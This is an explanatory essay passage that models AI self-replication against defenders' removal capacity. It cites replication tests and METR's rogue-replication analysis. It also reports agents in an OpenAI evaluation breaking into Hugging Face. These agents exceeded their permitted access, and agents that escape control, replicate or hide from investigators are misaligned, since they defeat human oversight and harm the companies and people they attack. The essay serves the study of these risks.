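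In both cases, defenders acted because the malware was harmful and noticeable. Its abundance contributed to that, but a quiet program with as many copies might have survived much longer. We also can't judge how defenders usually perform from two well-known operations, because successful takedowns are more likely to become known than populations that nobody found.

### Populations of AI copies

An AI system that could copy itself and pay for its own computing power would be harder to classify. In November 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents escape human control, earn money, and spend it on hardware to run more copies. METR found no decisive obstacle to such a population becoming large. It doubted that authorities could shut the population down, mainly because they would have to find nearly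 all of the copies, which might be spread over many places.

The growth rate in this scenario depends on money. If each copy needs hardware that costs C and earns a profit of p per day after its running costs, then at best

*r = p / C.*

If each copy needed $20,000 of hardware and cleared $100 a day, it would take 200 days to pay for another. The population would double about every 139 days, and a team removing 1,000 copies a day could control a population of up to 200,000. To double every ten days, each copy would have to earn back the price of its hardware in about two weeks. Copies that took over existing computers, as worms do, could multiply much faster. Renting hardware would also avoid the initial cost, but a sudden rise in demand would push up prices. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a population that buys its hardware might grow slowly enough for authorities to catch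 it if they look for it early. They also assume that earnings per copy stay constant, though a million copies selling the same service would probably each earn less than the first did.

#### What replication tests measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models can carry out the steps of replication. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, break replication into simpler tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files. The best model tested succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine when the institute counted just the hardest version of each. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

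These scores measure the ability to start, which is only one part of r. They come from simplified, controlled tasks, and an agent that can do each step separately may fail to do them all in order. If replication took ten steps and a copy succeeded at each one 60 per cent of the time, with no retries, it would complete all ten in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it would complete them in about 60 per cent. The ability to replicate could therefore appear quite suddenly while the scores on individual steps rose steadily. The tests also provide little evidence about K, because nobody in them is trying to remove the copies.

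METR addressed that part of the problem in a 2026 assessment of agents running without permission inside AI companies. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports its conclusion that agents from February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. METR warned that this could change quickly. The finding is reassuring about copies on a company's own computers, where one organisation controls the hardware and the power, but it does not carry over to METR's 2024 scenario, in which the copies are scattered among many owners.

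#### How long detection takes

An incident in July 2026 gives a rough idea of detection times. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were not a self-copying population, so the incident doesn't show how fast AI copies multiply or how hard they are to remove.

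The company running the agents took nine days from the start of the attack to identify them. If a population began with one copy and went unrecognised for that long, it would reach two copies with a doubling time of ten days, and 512 with a doubling time of one day. Defenders who could remove 1,000 copies a day would clear either population within a day. With a doubling time of 12 hours, the population would reach about 262,000, and defenders would need to remove more than 360,000 copies a day to shrink it.

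The real delay could be shorter or longer. These agents attacked a company that was likely to notice, and OpenAI could check its own records. Copies that harmed nobody at first would give investigators less to find, and if copies ran on other people's computers, no single company could identify them all. Hugging Face must have detected the attack before disclosing it, so the first alarm came sooner than the dates suggest, but removals can't start until somebody knows what to remove.
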